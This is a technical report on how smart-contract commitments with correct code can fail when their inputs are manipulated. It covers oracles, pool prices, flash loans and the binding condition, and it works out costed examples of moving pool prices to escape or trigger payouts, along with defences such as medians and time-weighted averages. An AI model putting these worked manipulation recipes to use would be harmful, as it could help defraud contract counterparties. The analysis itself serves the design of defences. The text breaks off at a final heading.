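# Manipulable inputs: how a commitment with honest code can fail through the data it reads

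## Commitments that run on outside data

A party makes a commitment when it gives up some of its own future choices so that somebody else can count on what it will do. Commitment code is a program that carries out such a promise or threat automatically, so that the party behind it, the committing party, cannot choose otherwise later. The counterparty is whoever relies on the commitment and has to decide whether to believe it. What the code does usually depends on an input, which is any value it takes from outside itself, such as a price or a measurement. A committing party that can influence the input may escape its promise even though the code runs exactly as written.

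The economist Thomas Schelling showed that a party can do better by limiting what it is able to do. The gain comes only through other people's behaviour, and *Conditional Recall* (2025), which reviews this line of work, adds that the commitment has value only if others believe it. Two strangers might both profit from a trade, but each would do better still by keeping their own goods once the other's have arrived. Since each knows this about the other, neither ships. A device that releases one side's goods if and only if the other side's arrive lets them trade without either having to become more honest.

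Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2025), in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, worked out a general version in which each player chooses a fixed rule for responding to the others instead of a single action. One of their cases is a public good, where each player's contribution helps everybody but is a net loss to the contributor. Without commitment, everyone does best to give the minimum. If each player is instead bound to match the average contribution of the others, rounded down, full contribution becomes an equilibrium, and a player who switches to giving nothing causes all the others to give nothing too. They also sketch a practical scheme in which each player puts down a deposit that caps what it can owe, and a coordinating program finds an outcome consistent with all the rules and moves the money.

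Some of the recent interest in commitment devices concerns AI agents. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) point out that instructions and agreements are only text, which cannot make an agent comply. The law does not generally recognize the agent as a person liable for a breach, and even if it did, liability would not by itself give the agent a reason to care. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents negotiate their own contracts, some of which compiled to code, in a game that mixes bargaining with navigation. The contracts could improve cooperation more than ordinary trading did.

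### Smart contracts and oracles

Commitment code today most often runs on a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that many independent computers, called nodes, keep in agreement. A smart contract is a program, stored and run on a blockchain, that holds assets and moves them by fixed rules. Gudmundsson and Hougaard treat it as unchangeable once its author has deployed it, and this permanence makes it attractive as a way of binding oneself. However, *SoK: Decentralized Finance (DeFi)* (Werner, Perez and colleagues, 2021), a survey of financial services built from smart contracts, describes a common, looser practice in which a small council keeps control of a system's settings and promises to hand that control over later.

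A smart contract cannot fetch data from outside its blockchain, because every node runs the same code and must get the same result for the nodes to agree on the shared record. *Oracles*, a page of the documentation for the Ethereum blockchain, gives the example of a contract that needs the current exchange rate. If each node requested the rate from a website, the figure would change between requests, and one node would compute 3 while another computed 7. The nodes therefore use only data already on the blockchain. *Chapter 11. Oracles*, from an O'Reilly programmers' handbook, draws two consequences: the contract has no source of randomness of its own, and outside data can reach it only in a transaction that somebody sends.

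An oracle is a mechanism that delivers outside facts to a smart contract, and a price oracle delivers prices. *Two thousand years of the oracle problem* (Caldarelli and Ornaghi, 2025) traces the idea to Mike Hearn, an early Bitcoin developer, who proposed in 2011 that a trusted third party should feed data to contracts. With a will, for instance, the third party would report the death and the code would release the inheritance.

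Parties who trust an oracle could let it run the whole agreement without a blockchain, but Eskandari and colleagues (2021), in *SoK: Oracles from the Ground Truth to Market Manipulation*, give three reasons to use it only for data. Supplying one figure takes less trust than holding the money, a respected institution will more readily publish data than operate a platform, and replacing a bad data source may be easier than rebuilding the system. These reasons are fair, but the parties must still place some trust in the oracle. It is easy to underestimate how much, because an oracle guarantees less than its name suggests. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, note that it can ensure only that a weather report came from a particular website, not that it rained.

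### Pools and loans

Three financial devices recur in the record of manipulated inputs. One is the automated market maker, or pool, a contract that holds two assets and sets their price from the ratio of its reserves. A trader buys one asset by paying in the other, which changes the ratio and therefore the price. If the reserves are small, a single trade can move the pool's price far from the price in the rest of the market. Other traders, called arbitrageurs, then profit by trading until the gap closes, but they need a chance to act before the price returns.

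A flash loan is an uncollateralized loan that the borrower must repay within the same blockchain transaction. The lender runs almost no risk because a transaction either succeeds completely or changes nothing, so failing to repay reverses the loan and everything the borrower did with it. A person with little capital can therefore control a large amount of money for the length of one transaction.

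In a collateralized loan, the borrower locks up assets worth more than the debt, much as at a pawnshop. If the assets' value falls below a set threshold, outsiders called liquidators may pay off the debt and buy the assets at a discount. Werner and colleagues report that lending of this kind was the largest use of decentralized finance in April 2022, when the whole field held over $150 billion.

Such a loan is a commitment, although it isn't advertised as one. The borrower agrees in advance that if the collateral becomes too cheap, the lender can take it and sell it without going to court or getting further consent. But the borrower has a strong interest in the price that triggers the sale. If the reported price is too high, the sale is delayed, and the borrower can also take out a larger loan than the collateral can support.

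### Three ways a commitment can mislead

A counterparty can read a clear promise and still be wrong about what it will get when the code does not do what it appears to do. In June 2016 an attacker drained about $50 million from The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract. The fund's code sent money out before reducing the recipient's balance, so the attacker could withdraw the same balance repeatedly.

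In other cases the code matches its specification exactly, but the specification has a loophole. Ciliberto and colleagues write that enforcement "cannot repair an agreement that says the wrong thing". They use the example of a family that hires a travel agency's AI agent and caps its spending at 2,000 euros, fees included. If the drafters had forgotten the fees, the agent could have overspent and still shown that every booking respected the cap.

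In the remaining case, the code and specification are both sound, but somebody manipulates the input. Such manipulation is much older than computers. Caldarelli and Ornaghi recount that Herodotus and Thucydides both tell how Athenians bribed the Pythia, the priestess who spoke for Apollo at Delphi, to influence the Spartans. The Spartans were heeding the god as they always had, but the answer they received was one the Athenians had bought.

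From here on, this report covers only moved inputs. The line between a moved input and a bad specification is not perfectly sharp, since a specification that relies on a corruptible source could itself be called bad. The distinction is still worth drawing because the fault does not show in the specification's text. The same clause may hold when it refers to a busy market and fail when it refers to a nearly empty one.

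### What the code may read

Prices are the best documented inputs, but code can act on many others, including the absence of an objection. Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, ordinarily settles bets this way, through an oracle. According to *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026), somebody states the outcome and puts up a bond, and the statement stands if nobody challenges it during a waiting period. A separate mechanism decides disputed claims.

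| Input | How somebody could influence it |
| --- | --- |
| Price | Trade heavily in the market that supplies it, or corrupt whoever reports it. |
| Pool balance | Trade with the pool, or add or withdraw assets, just before the code looks. |
| Time | Delay or hurry the transaction that triggers the reading; Werner and colleagues note that miners, who assemble the blocks of transactions, also control their order. |
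| Randomness | Predict the number, or control the party or the block data that produces it. |
| Absence of an event | Keep the objection from arriving: pay off the objector, or block the message until the deadline has passed. |
| Sensor reading | Tamper with the device, or change conditions right beside it. |
| Vote | Buy voting rights or voters; Eskandari and colleagues warn that one actor can accumulate enough rights to sway the result. |
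| A model's verdict | Change the evidence that the model sees, such as the photos and reviews from which it rates a hotel. |

The last row comes from the travel contract of Ciliberto and colleagues, in which the parties fix a model and a prompt when they sign and agree to treat the model's verdict as the truth. Repeated requests to rate the same hotel on the same evidence always return the recorded rating, so the agent cannot keep asking until it gets a better one. This does not protect against a hotel that posts flattering photos before the model first rates it.

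### The path of an input

Information about an event passes through several steps before code acts on it, and somebody can interfere at each step. For example, a crop insurer might deposit money in a smart contract that pays a farmer if less than 20 millimetres of rain falls in June. The insurer is the committing party, and it wants the recorded rainfall to be high.

The path starts with a fact, in this case rainfall, which the parties have to define precisely. Eskandari and colleagues observe that data can be sensitive to small details of definition. Rain on the farmer's field, for example, is a different quantity from rain at the nearest airport. The rain then has to be measured, and the gauge can break, or someone with access to it can alter it or pour water in.

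Someone must then report the reading. *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026) points out that an attacker can poison a blockchain's data providers instead of breaking the blockchain itself, for example by stealing the providers' access keys or diverting their internet traffic. To depend less on any one reporter, many oracles collect several reports and combine them into a single value. One extreme report can shift an average by any amount, whereas a median, the middle value, stays near the honest reports as long as they are in the majority. Having many reporters gives little protection, though, if they all copy the same weather station. Some systems add a dispute period at this stage, which gives time to correct an error but delays the answer.

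Delivery puts the value on the blockchain. *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi* (Xiong, Liu and Li, 2026) distinguishes push from pull designs. In a push design, the reporters send an update whenever the value has moved by more than a set amount or a set time has passed. In a pull design, they only sign the data, and a user fetches it onto the blockchain when needed. Pushed data can be out of date by the time it is used. A pull design is faster, but it leaves open who fetches the data and when.

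The last step is the contract's reading of the data. A smart contract cannot run on its own; somebody has to send the transaction that triggers it, and systems often pay outsiders to do so. The contract's author also decides what it reads, whether the latest value or an average over some earlier period. Caldarelli and Ornaghi count this choice among the contract's responsibilities, since authentic data can still be wrong for the purpose. Xiong and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of seven real attacks, which divided the life of oracle data into five stages and found that attackers struck most often at the "election" stage, where the system picks the value to use. Seven cases is a small sample, but the finding is a reason to examine more than the reporters' honesty.

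### A promise that depends on one price

Suppose throughout that agent A promises to pay agent B $1 million if the price of a token, read once at noon from one pool, is below $0.80. B might own a large stock of the token and want protection against a fall in its price. A has already locked the $1 million in the contract, which sends it to B if the condition holds and back to A if it does not. The code has no bugs and matches what both sides intended. The token's true price, meaning its price across the wider market, is $0.70, so A ought to pay.

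This arrangement removes most of the steps in the path. The fact is the wider market price, and the pool's ratio serves as its measurement. Because the pool is already on the blockchain, nobody has to report the figure, as Eskandari and colleagues note of such cases, and there is nothing to aggregate. Designers have good reason to like this, since there is no reporter to bribe. But anyone, including A, can change the number directly by trading in the pool. In practice, "noon" means whenever a transaction first triggers the reading at or after twelve o'clock, in whatever order the block's maker has placed it. If the pool shows $0.80 or more at that instant, the contract returns the deposit to A and B gets nothing, although the token still sells for $0.70 everywhere else.

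## When an influenceable input stops a commitment from binding

If lifting the pool's price to $0.80 costs A less than the $1 million it would save, A has a reason to break its promise, and the contract will allow it. The same comparison determines whether any commitment code binds, and stating it exactly brings out cases that are easy to miss.

### The binding condition

The commitment code is a function f that takes an input x and returns an action f(x). In the example, x is the price that the contract reads, and f(x) is either "pay B" or "return the deposit to A". The true state is t, here the wider market price of $0.70. If nobody interferes, the code reads t. The committing party can make it read x instead at a cost k(t, x), which is the least it must lose to do so. Leaving the input alone is free, so k(t, t) = 0. Write u for the committing party's payoff from an action, in dollars.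 The commitment binds in state t only if, for every x that the party could produce,

u(f(x)) − k(t, x) ≤ u(f(t)).

The left side is what the party gets by manipulating the input, minus the cost of doing so, and the right side is what it gets by leaving the input alone. The cost k includes only money the party doesn't recover. A might have to buy $5 million of tokens to lift the price, but if it can sell most of them back afterwards, k is only the difference between what it paid and what it got back.

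At a true price of $0.70, honest execution costs A $1 million, so the right side is −$1 million. If the reading is $0.80 instead, A gets the deposit back, so the left side is 0 − k. A therefore keeps the promise only if k is at least $1 million. If the attempt to manipulate the reading might fail, A has less to gain from it, and a smaller k is enough to deter A.

The condition can hold at one token price and fail at another. Suppose each cent of movement costs A $50,000. If the token is at $0.70, A must move the price ten cents, which costs $500,000, and it escapes the promise. At $0.60, A must move the price twenty cents, which costs the full $1 million, so it gains nothing. The promise therefore binds if the token has fallen to $0.60 or lower, and fails between $0.60 and $0.80.

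*Falsification-proof non-market allocation mechanisms* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2026) uses a condition of the same form for scores that decide who gets a school place, public housing or a green label. A rule is falsification-proof if faking a higher score never improves an applicant's chances by more than the faking costs. A sharp cutoff, like the one at $0.80 in A's promise, fails this test because an applicant just below it can gain the whole prize with a small, low-cost lie.

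### The commitment as a bond

If A can escape a commitment by manipulating the input at cost k, the commitment is worth no more to B than a bond of size k, a sum that A would forfeit to B for breaking its word. A pays what it owes if that is at most k, but otherwise it manipulates the input and B receives nothing.

B cannot get past this limit by bargaining. Suppose k is $500,000 and B offers to refund part of the $1 million if A does not manipulate the price. A can already save $500,000 by manipulating it, so A will want at least that much back, and B keeps at most $500,000. Locking the full $1 million in the contract protects B only against A's running out of money or refusing to pay.

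Blockchain designers already reason about security this way. Many blockchains rely on validators, who check transactions and put up a deposit, called a stake, that they lose if they cheat. In *Robust Restaking Networks*, Durvasula and Roughgarden (2024) describe the usual test, under which a system counts as safe if attackers would lose more in stake than they could earn from the attack. In a typical design, attackers must sacrifice at least a third of all the stake, so the system passes the test if the profit from an attack is less than that amount.

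A real bond is better for B in one way, because a forfeited bond can go to the injured party, whereas the money A loses by moving a price goes to whoever trades against A.

### Many contracts on one input

Suppose A has sold the same protection to ten buyers instead of one, for $200,000 each, and that k is $1 million. Every buyer who looks only at their own contract will conclude that it is safe by a factor of five. But all ten contracts read the same pool at noon, so A pays k once and saves $2 million. The left side of the condition should therefore be A's payoff from everything it holds that depends on x, including side bets on the price.

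For a given total at stake, the risk of manipulation is greatest when one party has made all the promises. Ten different parties would have to share the cost of moving the price, and each would prefer that the others pay.

Durvasula and Roughgarden study a closely related problem called restaking, in which validators use one deposit to guarantee their honesty in several services at once. In one of their examples, three validators can corrupt four services, gaining 4 units while losing only 3 units of stake. *The Cost of Secure Restaking vs. Proof-of-Stake* (2025) uses the same test, comparing the summed gains with the total stake lost. A service's own figures aren't enough to show whether it is safe. Another of Durvasula and Roughgarden's examples has three services, each worth 1 unit to an attacker, and three validators with 1 unit of stake each. Every validator guards two services, and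 an attack on a service needs both of its guards, so each service has twice as much stake behind it as an attacker could gain from it. Yet if one validator drops out, the other two can attack all three services, including the one the missing validator never guarded, and gain 3 units while losing 2.

The services in a restaking system are known, but nobody can list every contract that reads a public input. *Augur* (2015), the design paper of a betting platform, describes this problem. Holders of the platform's token report the outcomes of events. As a last resort, a dispute splits the platform into rival versions, and each holder moves tokens to the version they support. The version with the most tokens wins, but tokens in a version with a false outcome should become worthless, and that loss is the attacker's cost. The possible gain is all the money in the platform's unsettled bets plus all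 the money in outside bets that copy its results, which the paper calls parasitic markets. The platform can measure the money in its own bets but not in the outside ones, since anyone can set those up privately, so *Augur* concedes that nobody can be objectively certain that the oracle is secure.

It assumes that the outside bets are at most half as large as the platform's own, so an attacker could gain at most 1.5 times the money in the platform's unsettled bets. If at least a fifth of all tokens would go to the truthful version, that fifth must be worth at least as much as the attacker could gain, so the tokens' total value must be at least 7.5 times the money in those bets. However, the one-half limit is only a guess, and the platform could not detect whether outside bets had exceeded it.

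### Promises, threats and the direction of the push

In the running example, a promise to pay, B can also profit from moving the contract's input. If the token's true price is $0.85, A owes nothing, but B collects $1 million if it can push the pool below $0.80 at noon. The contract therefore works only if avoiding the trigger is too expensive for A when the true price is low, and causing it is too expensive for B when the true price is high. These costs can differ a great deal. B would push the price down by selling tokens, and it already has a large stock of them.

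Collateralized loans can be manipulated in the same two directions. As Hernando-Veciana (2026) points out in *From Means to Medians*, the borrower wants a high price, but an outsider may want a low one because it can force the sale of someone else's collateral.

A broken promise loses the counterparty money, whereas a threat that can be escaped loses the party that made it its influence. Suppose two firms, A and B, sell the same product, and A wants to stop B from undercutting it. A locks $1 million in a contract that will spend the money on a price war if B's posted price falls below $10. The war would hurt both firms, so once B has undercut, A would rather have its money back. If A can make the contract read B's price as $10 for less than it would save by calling off the war, B can see that the war will never start, so the threat won't deter it. A threat is also harder to judge from its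 record than a promise, because a threat that works is never carried out, so B can't tell from years without a price war whether A could have escaped.

B too can get around the threat, by cutting its price and making the contract keep reading $10. The threat deters B only if faking that reading costs B more than it would gain from undercutting unpunished.

Finally, somebody may trigger the penalty even though B has complied. Suppose a contract gives A B's deposit whenever B misses a delivery. A then gains by making an on-time delivery look late. If B expects to lose the deposit whatever it does, the penalty gives it no reason to deliver. A threat therefore needs an input that A can't easily manipulate, either to avoid carrying out the threat or to punish B when B has complied.

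### When the counterparty does not know the cost

B rarely knows k, so it has to weigh the possibilities. Suppose B thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that A could move the price for $200,000 and a 10 per cent chance that it would cost $2 million. In states where A ought to pay, a promise of $1 million pays out only in the second case, so it is worth $100,000 on average. A promise of $200,000 pays out in both cases, so it is worth the full $200,000, twice as much as the larger promise.

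A probably has a better idea of k than B does, because A knows how many tokens it holds, whom it can borrow from and what other bets it has riding on the price. This makes a generous offer suspicious, since the parties who can escape most cheaply lose least by promising a lot. The difference in knowledge also hurts an honest A with a high k, because B will not pay full value for a promise it cannot check. An honest A does better to choose an input whose cost of manipulation B can estimate.

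The relevant value of k is also its value when the input is read. If A supplied much of the pool's reserves and withdraws them at 11:59, B's estimate from the day of signing is useless.

### Falsification and verification

Economists studied such contracts long before smart contracts existed, using two different models. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) assumed that one party has a random income only it can see, which an audit can reveal at a cost. Without an audit, the payment cannot depend on income, because the party would report whatever income made the payment smallest. The best contract in his basic model is therefore a fixed payment, with an audit and a lower payment when income falls below a cutoff. This is roughly an ordinary loan, with bankruptcy as the audit. Townsend also found that random audits could do better than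 audits triggered by a fixed rule.

Lacker and Weinberg's *Optimal Contracts Under Costly State Falsification* (1989) starts from a different problem, in which the outcome is public but one party can spend resources to falsify it. Picard's *Economic Analysis of Insurance Fraud* (2025) describes how both approaches apply to insurance. The insurer can pay to check a claim under costly state verification, while under costly state falsification the policyholder pays to exaggerate a claim without being detected.

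Code that acts on its input without checking it is in the second position, since it cannot tell how the number was produced. A dispute period adds some verification, but only if the check can reveal a problem. In the running example, an auditor who checked the pool's records would confirm that it did show $0.80 at noon. To expose a problem, the auditor would have to compare the pool with the wider market, and the contract would have to allow that comparison to change the result.

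The main lesson of the falsification model is that payments should respond less steeply to the reported outcome. Suppose falsifying the outcome by one dollar costs a party 60 cents. If the contract pays one dollar more for each additional dollar reported, the party gains 40 cents by lying. If it pays only 50 cents more, the party loses 10 cents by lying and does better to tell the truth.

In Lacker and Weinberg's model, a party who dislikes risk has an uncertain income and trades with one who does not mind risk. If reports were always honest, the first party could hand over every extra dollar it earned in return for a steady income. Under the best contract that leaves no reason to falsify, its payment to the other party is constant over the lowest outcomes and then rises by less than a dollar for each extra dollar earned, so the first party keeps some of its risk. The best contract overall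 may allow some falsification, although never at the very highest outcomes.

Insurance gives some evidence that the idea matters in practice. Crocker and Tennyson (2002), in *Insurance Fraud and Optimal Claims Settlement Strategies*, considered claims that an audit can't expose, and concluded that the insurer should pay less than an extra dollar for each extra dollar claimed. They predicted that underpayment would be greatest for the injuries that are easiest to exaggerate, and they report that data on car-accident claims are consistent with this. The data covered nearly 13,000 claims, according to the University of Michigan's *Study Shows Insurers Underpay Claims To Discourage Fraud*. This approach also underpays honest claimants.

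### What a smoother payout would do

A's promise is all or nothing, so a one-cent rise in the price, from $0.79 to $0.80, changes the payment by $1 million. A smoother version could pay $1 million if the price is $0.60 or less, nothing if it is $0.80 or more, and an amount that falls linearly in between. Each cent within that range would then change the payment by $50,000.

If moving the price by a cent still costs A $50,000, then at a true price of $0.70 A owes $500,000 and would have to spend $500,000 to avoid paying it, so A gains nothing by manipulating the price. The same is true at every other price on the slope. A cautious designer would make the slope slightly gentler, so that A strictly loses by manipulating. If B faces the same cost per cent, it has no reason to push the price down either.

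This gives B weaker protection, since it wanted $1 million at $0.70 and gets half of that. The original contract, though, would have paid B nothing at $0.70, because A would have escaped its obligation. The parties could also shift the whole slope upwards, so that B gets $1 million at $0.70 and smaller sums up to $0.90, but A will charge more because it is covering more situations.

All of this depends on k growing with the distance that the price moves. Hernando-Veciana argues that manipulation can also have a fixed cost for each distorted price, such as the cost of getting a transaction into the right place in a block, and that flash loans can make the part that grows with distance negligible. Suppose A could set the pool to any price for a flat $300,000. It would honour the smoother contract when it owed less than that, for instance at $0.75, and manipulate the price to escape whenever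 it owed more. B would be paid for small falls in the token but not for large ones, the reverse of what most people want from insurance. When manipulation has a fixed cost, the parties have to limit the total payment as well as its slope. Perez-Richet and Skreta reach a related result for cases where falsification has economies of scale. Large lies then constrain the designer, so a rule that deters every small lie may still fail to deter a large one.

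The code can also restrict the values of x that it accepts. Arora, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *SecPLF*, propose that a lending contract remember the last price it saw and refuse to use the oracle if the price has since moved too far. They set the limit at the smallest distortion that would make an attack profitable. This meets the binding condition without changing k, by excluding the readings that would be worth paying for. But the contract also needs a safe response to a refused price. If A's contract returned the deposit whenever the price looked suspicious, A could recover the deposit just by making the price look suspicious.

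### Reputation, and the inputs of ordinary contracts

This account may make people seem too ruthless. Many firms would not rig a price to save $1 million, because a blockchain keeps a public record of every trade, and customers would find out and leave. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), who study cooperation among self-interested agents, accept that concern for reputation is sometimes enough to make actors keep their promises.

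This is true, but it does not change the condition, because such losses belong in k. Perez-Richet and Skreta define the cost of falsification to include expected penalties and the psychological cost of lying. If exposure would cost A $5 million in future business, and the manipulation has a 40 per cent chance of being traced to A, reputation adds $2 million to k. That is enough to protect B's $1 million. But because A can lose its reputation only once, it would not protect $20 million spread over many contracts.

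The addition is close to zero for some parties. A public record shows which account made a trade, but it may not show who controls the account, and a large purchase may have an innocent explanation. An anonymous trader can start again under a new address. If an operator can retire an AI agent and launch another, the first agent's reputation may not carry over unless others can link the new agent to the same operator. Willis and colleagues also point out that it is unclear whether artificial agents will share the norms that help humans cooperate, so a counterparty should not assume that an agent is reluctant to lie. Legal penalties also add to k, weighted by the chance that a court can reach the party responsible.

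The opposite objection is that the condition proves too much, because every contract relies on facts that somebody could fake, and commerce still works. A supplier can forge a delivery note, and a driver can exaggerate a whiplash injury. *Evidence Arbitrage* (Sanchirico and Triantis, 2004) examines how the prospect of fabricated evidence affects the contracts that people write, with a focus on ordinary courts.

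No commitment binds at every possible stake, and a counterparty who demanded an unfakeable input would never sign anything. Whether a commitment binds depends on how large k, the cost of manipulating the input, is compared with the total value that depends on that input. A few promises of $1 million each can safely rely on a price that would cost $100 million to move, but not even one can safely rely on a price that would cost $10,000 to move, even if the code is identical. Ordinary contracts also have some protection that simple commitment code lacks. A judge who sees that a price jumped at noon and fell back a minute later can ask why, but code that read the price once, during the jump, will already have returned A's deposit.

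## What it costs to move a price

The cost k of moving A's price has so far been assumed. When the price comes from a pool, anyone can calculate k, because the pool sets its price by a fixed formula from publicly visible reserves.

### The formula

Suppose a pool holds x tokens and y dollars. (In this section x is a number of tokens, not the input of the binding condition.) The most common design, the constant-product pool, accepts any trade that keeps xy equal to a constant K. If a trader adds dy dollars and takes out dx tokens, then (x − dx)(y + dy) = xy. For a very small trade this gives dy/dx = y/x, so the pool's price is y/x dollars per token.

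To raise the price by a factor r, a trader buys tokens until y/x is r times what it was. Since xy stays the same, the dollars must grow by a factor of √r and the tokens must shrink by the same factor. The trader therefore pays in y(√r − 1) dollars and receives x(1 − 1/√r) tokens, which are worth y(1 − 1/√r) dollars at the old price. The difference is the trader's loss:

y(√r + 1/√r − 2).

Müller, Moumeni and Messaoudi (2026), in *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles*, use this loss as their measure of an attack's cost. They value the tokens at the price in the wider market, which they assume the attacker's trades do not affect. Pushing the price down by the same factor costs the same amount. For a pool with $10 million on the dollar side, the formula gives these figures:

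| Price multiplied by | Dollars the trader pays in | Dollars the trader loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | $488,000 | $22,700 |
| 2 | $4.14 million | $1.21 million |
| 10 | $21.6 million | $14.8 million |

For small pushes, the loss grows with the square of the push. A 1 per cent push in this pool loses only about $250, and a 2 per cent push loses about four times as much.

Xiong and colleagues reproduced an attack in which a trade of 50 ether, Ethereum's currency, cut ether's price in a pool by 55.56 per cent, to $888.89. The formula gives exactly this result for a pool that starts with 100 ether at $2,000 each.

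### The cost of escaping A's promise

Suppose A's pool holds $10 million and about 14.3 million tokens, priced at $0.70 each. A wants the contract to read $0.80, so r is about 1.143. A pays in about $690,000 and receives about 923,000 tokens, at an average of just under $0.75 each. The tokens are worth about $646,000 in the wider market, so A loses about $44,600 on the trade but avoids a $1 million payment.

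The pool would need to hold about $224 million in dollars, and tokens of the same value, for the loss to equal the $1 million at stake. If it held only $10 million in dollars, A would have reason to honour the promise only if the token had fallen below about 43 cents.

B's attack costs even less if the true price is $0.85 and A owes nothing. B can sell the pool about $308,000 worth of tokens, which lowers the price to $0.80, and a tiny further sale triggers the payment. B loses about $9,200 and collects $1 million.

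These figures also undermine the smoother payout described earlier, in which each extra cent on the price saved A $50,000. That contract worked only if each cent also cost A $50,000, but in this pool the first cent above $0.70 costs about $500. If each cent saved A less, A would gain less from a small push but would still gain, because a small enough push always costs A less than it saves.

### Reversing the trade

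The loss formula assumes that the contract takes a single reading, that the pool charges no fee and that other people trade the price back. A loses money only because of this trading. After A's purchase, the pool pays more than 70 cents for tokens that cost 70 cents elsewhere. Arbitrageurs sell to it until the gap closes, and their profit equals A's $44,600 loss.

A can buy the tokens, trigger the noon reading and sell the tokens back to the pool in one transaction. Nobody else can trade in between, so A recovers everything except the fees. Hernando-Veciana derives the fee cost of such a round trip. At a fee of 0.3 per cent, A would pay about $3,900 to escape its $1 million promise. A could borrow the $690,000 it needs through a flash loan. Werner and colleagues conclude that nobody should use a pool's instantaneous price as an oracle.

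A still has to make sure that its own transaction triggers the reading. B can also send a trigger at noon, and the two may bid against each other for the earlier place in the block. Hernando-Veciana notes that such payments for priority often far exceed ordinary transaction fees, so they could be A's largest expense.

### Reading several pools

A contract can combine prices from several pools. Müller and colleagues compare weighted means with weighted medians and ask which weights make an attack most expensive.

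To move a weighted median, an attacker has to move the prices in pools that carry at least half of the total weight, so it will look for pools with a lot of weight but little money in them. For a median, the best defence is to weight each pool by the dollars it holds (liquidity weights), however far the attacker wants to move the price. No pool then offers more weight per dollar than another, and the attacker must move the prices in pools that hold at least half of all the dollars.

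Weighting pools by liquidity is also best for a mean if the push is small. The loss from a small push grows with the square of the push, so the attacker loses least by pushing every pool by the same amount. It then loses as much as it would in a single pool holding all the dollars. With many pools of similar size, this is about twice the cost of moving the median.

The advantage of spreading the effort across pools disappears for large pushes. In a single pool, each further step up in price costs more than the last until the price has tripled. After that, each step costs less, because the pool has so few tokens left that even a small purchase moves its price a long way. An attacker who has pushed one pool past three times its starting price may therefore do better to keep pushing that pool than to spread the effort.

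Suppose an oracle gives liquidity weights to one pool with $1 million on the dollar side and another with $99 million. The formula gives the following losses:

| Oracle price multiplied by | Mean, pushing both pools equally | Mean, pushing only the small pool | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.14 (from $0.70 to $0.80) | $446,000 | $2.2 million | $441,000 |
| 2 | $12.1 million | $8.1 million | $12.0 million |
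| 10 | $148 million | $28 million | $146 million |

To multiply the mean by ten, an attacker can push the price in the small pool to about 900 times its normal level and leave the large pool alone. Ignoring the small pool would be better for the designer because it would raise the attacker's loss from about $28 million to $146 million. Müller and colleagues show that no single set of weights for a mean works best against price changes of every size. For large changes, they suggest weighting each pool by the square of the dollars it holds, which gives small pools very little influence.

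All this assumes that nobody trades between the pools before the oracle reads them. If arbitrageurs have brought the pools to the same price, the mean and median are equal, and the attacker's loss depends only on the total dollars in all the pools. A's promise would again need about $224 million, this time across all the pools combined. But arbitrageurs can't trade during A's own transaction, and fees discourage them from closing small price gaps.

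### When a median beats a mean

Hernando-Veciana compares the two without assuming that the attacker's cost comes from a pool. The result depends on how the fixed cost of distorting each price compares with the variable cost, which grows with the distance the price is moved. Suppose an oracle reads nine identical prices and an attacker wants to raise its answer by 10 cents.

Suppose distorting a price costs $10,000 however far it moves. An attacker can raise the mean of the nine prices by 10 cents by moving one price 90 cents, for $10,000. Raising the median by 10 cents requires moving five prices, for $50,000. If instead there is no fixed cost and moving a price by c cents costs c² dollars, the cheapest way to raise the mean by 10 cents is to move all nine prices by 10 cents, for $900. Raising the median by the same amount requires moving five prices by 10 cents each, for $500.

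In general, a median is the hardest benchmark to manipulate when manipulation has only fixed costs, and a mean is the hardest when it has only variable costs that rise ever more steeply. With both kinds of cost, the best choice is often a trimmed mean, which drops a share of the highest and lowest prices before averaging. The larger the fixed costs, the more it should drop. The proof relies on finding a cheapest attack that leaves the prices symmetric around their new centre. Any reasonable benchmark would move with that centre, so no other could be more expensive to move.

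Hernando-Veciana uses this to explain why traditional benchmarks such as the 4pm exchange-rate fix are means, while popular blockchain oracles use medians. Variable costs matter more in traditional markets, where manipulation takes sustained trading, and fixed costs matter more on a blockchain. The proofs assume that honest prices are either identical or spread symmetrically around the true one. Even so, the result supports using a median for a contract like A's, where the attacker can reverse its trade within one transaction.

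### Averaging over time

A contract can also use a pool's average price over a longer period. Uniswap, a large exchange made up of such pools, provides the data for this time-weighted average price. Each pool counts only the price at the end of a block, so moving the price and reversing it within one transaction does not affect the average. An attacker has to leave the price distorted until the next block, when arbitrageurs can normally trade against it.

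Suppose A's contract reads a 30-minute average, which covers 150 of Ethereum's 12-second blocks. A could hold the pool at $0.80 throughout by buying again every time arbitrageurs brought the price down. At $44,600 a block, this would cost about $6.7 million, far more than the $1 million at stake. The same $10 million pool would therefore be enough to make the promise binding.

An attacker can instead push the price much further in a single block. To raise an ordinary (arithmetic) average of n blocks by a factor of R, the attacker has to multiply that block's price by 1 + n(R − 1). ChainSecurity's *Why is Oracle Manipulation after the Merge so cheap?* (2022) gives the example of doubling a 100-block average by raising the price to 101 times its normal level for one block.

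Mackinga, Nadahalli and Wattenhofer (2022), in *TWAP Oracle Attacks*, showed that a single push can be cheaper than holding the price in every block. In a $10 million pool, an attacker who doubles the 100-block average loses about $81 million with one push and $121 million with a hundred smaller ones. But for A's smaller distortion, the single push is worse. A would have to multiply the price by about 22 and would lose about $29 million.

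The third version of Uniswap uses a geometric average, which multiplies the n prices together and takes the nth root. A single extreme price then counts for much less, and the attacker has to multiply it by Rⁿ. If the attacker can hold the price for m blocks, the multiple falls to R^(n/m), according to a formula in *Oracle Manipulation 101* (2024), a post that promotes a rival oracle. The table shows how far the attacker must push the price to raise a 150-block average by 20 per cent:

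| Blocks for which the attacker holds the price | Multiple needed, arithmetic average | Multiple needed, geometric average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 31 | about 750 billion |
| 2 | 16 | about 870,000 |
| 10 | 4 | 15 |
| 30 | 2 | 2.5 |

The geometric average makes a brief spike futile, but it gives no extra protection against an attacker who holds the price throughout the window. That attack would still cost A about $6.7 million.

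### Who can hold a price between blocks

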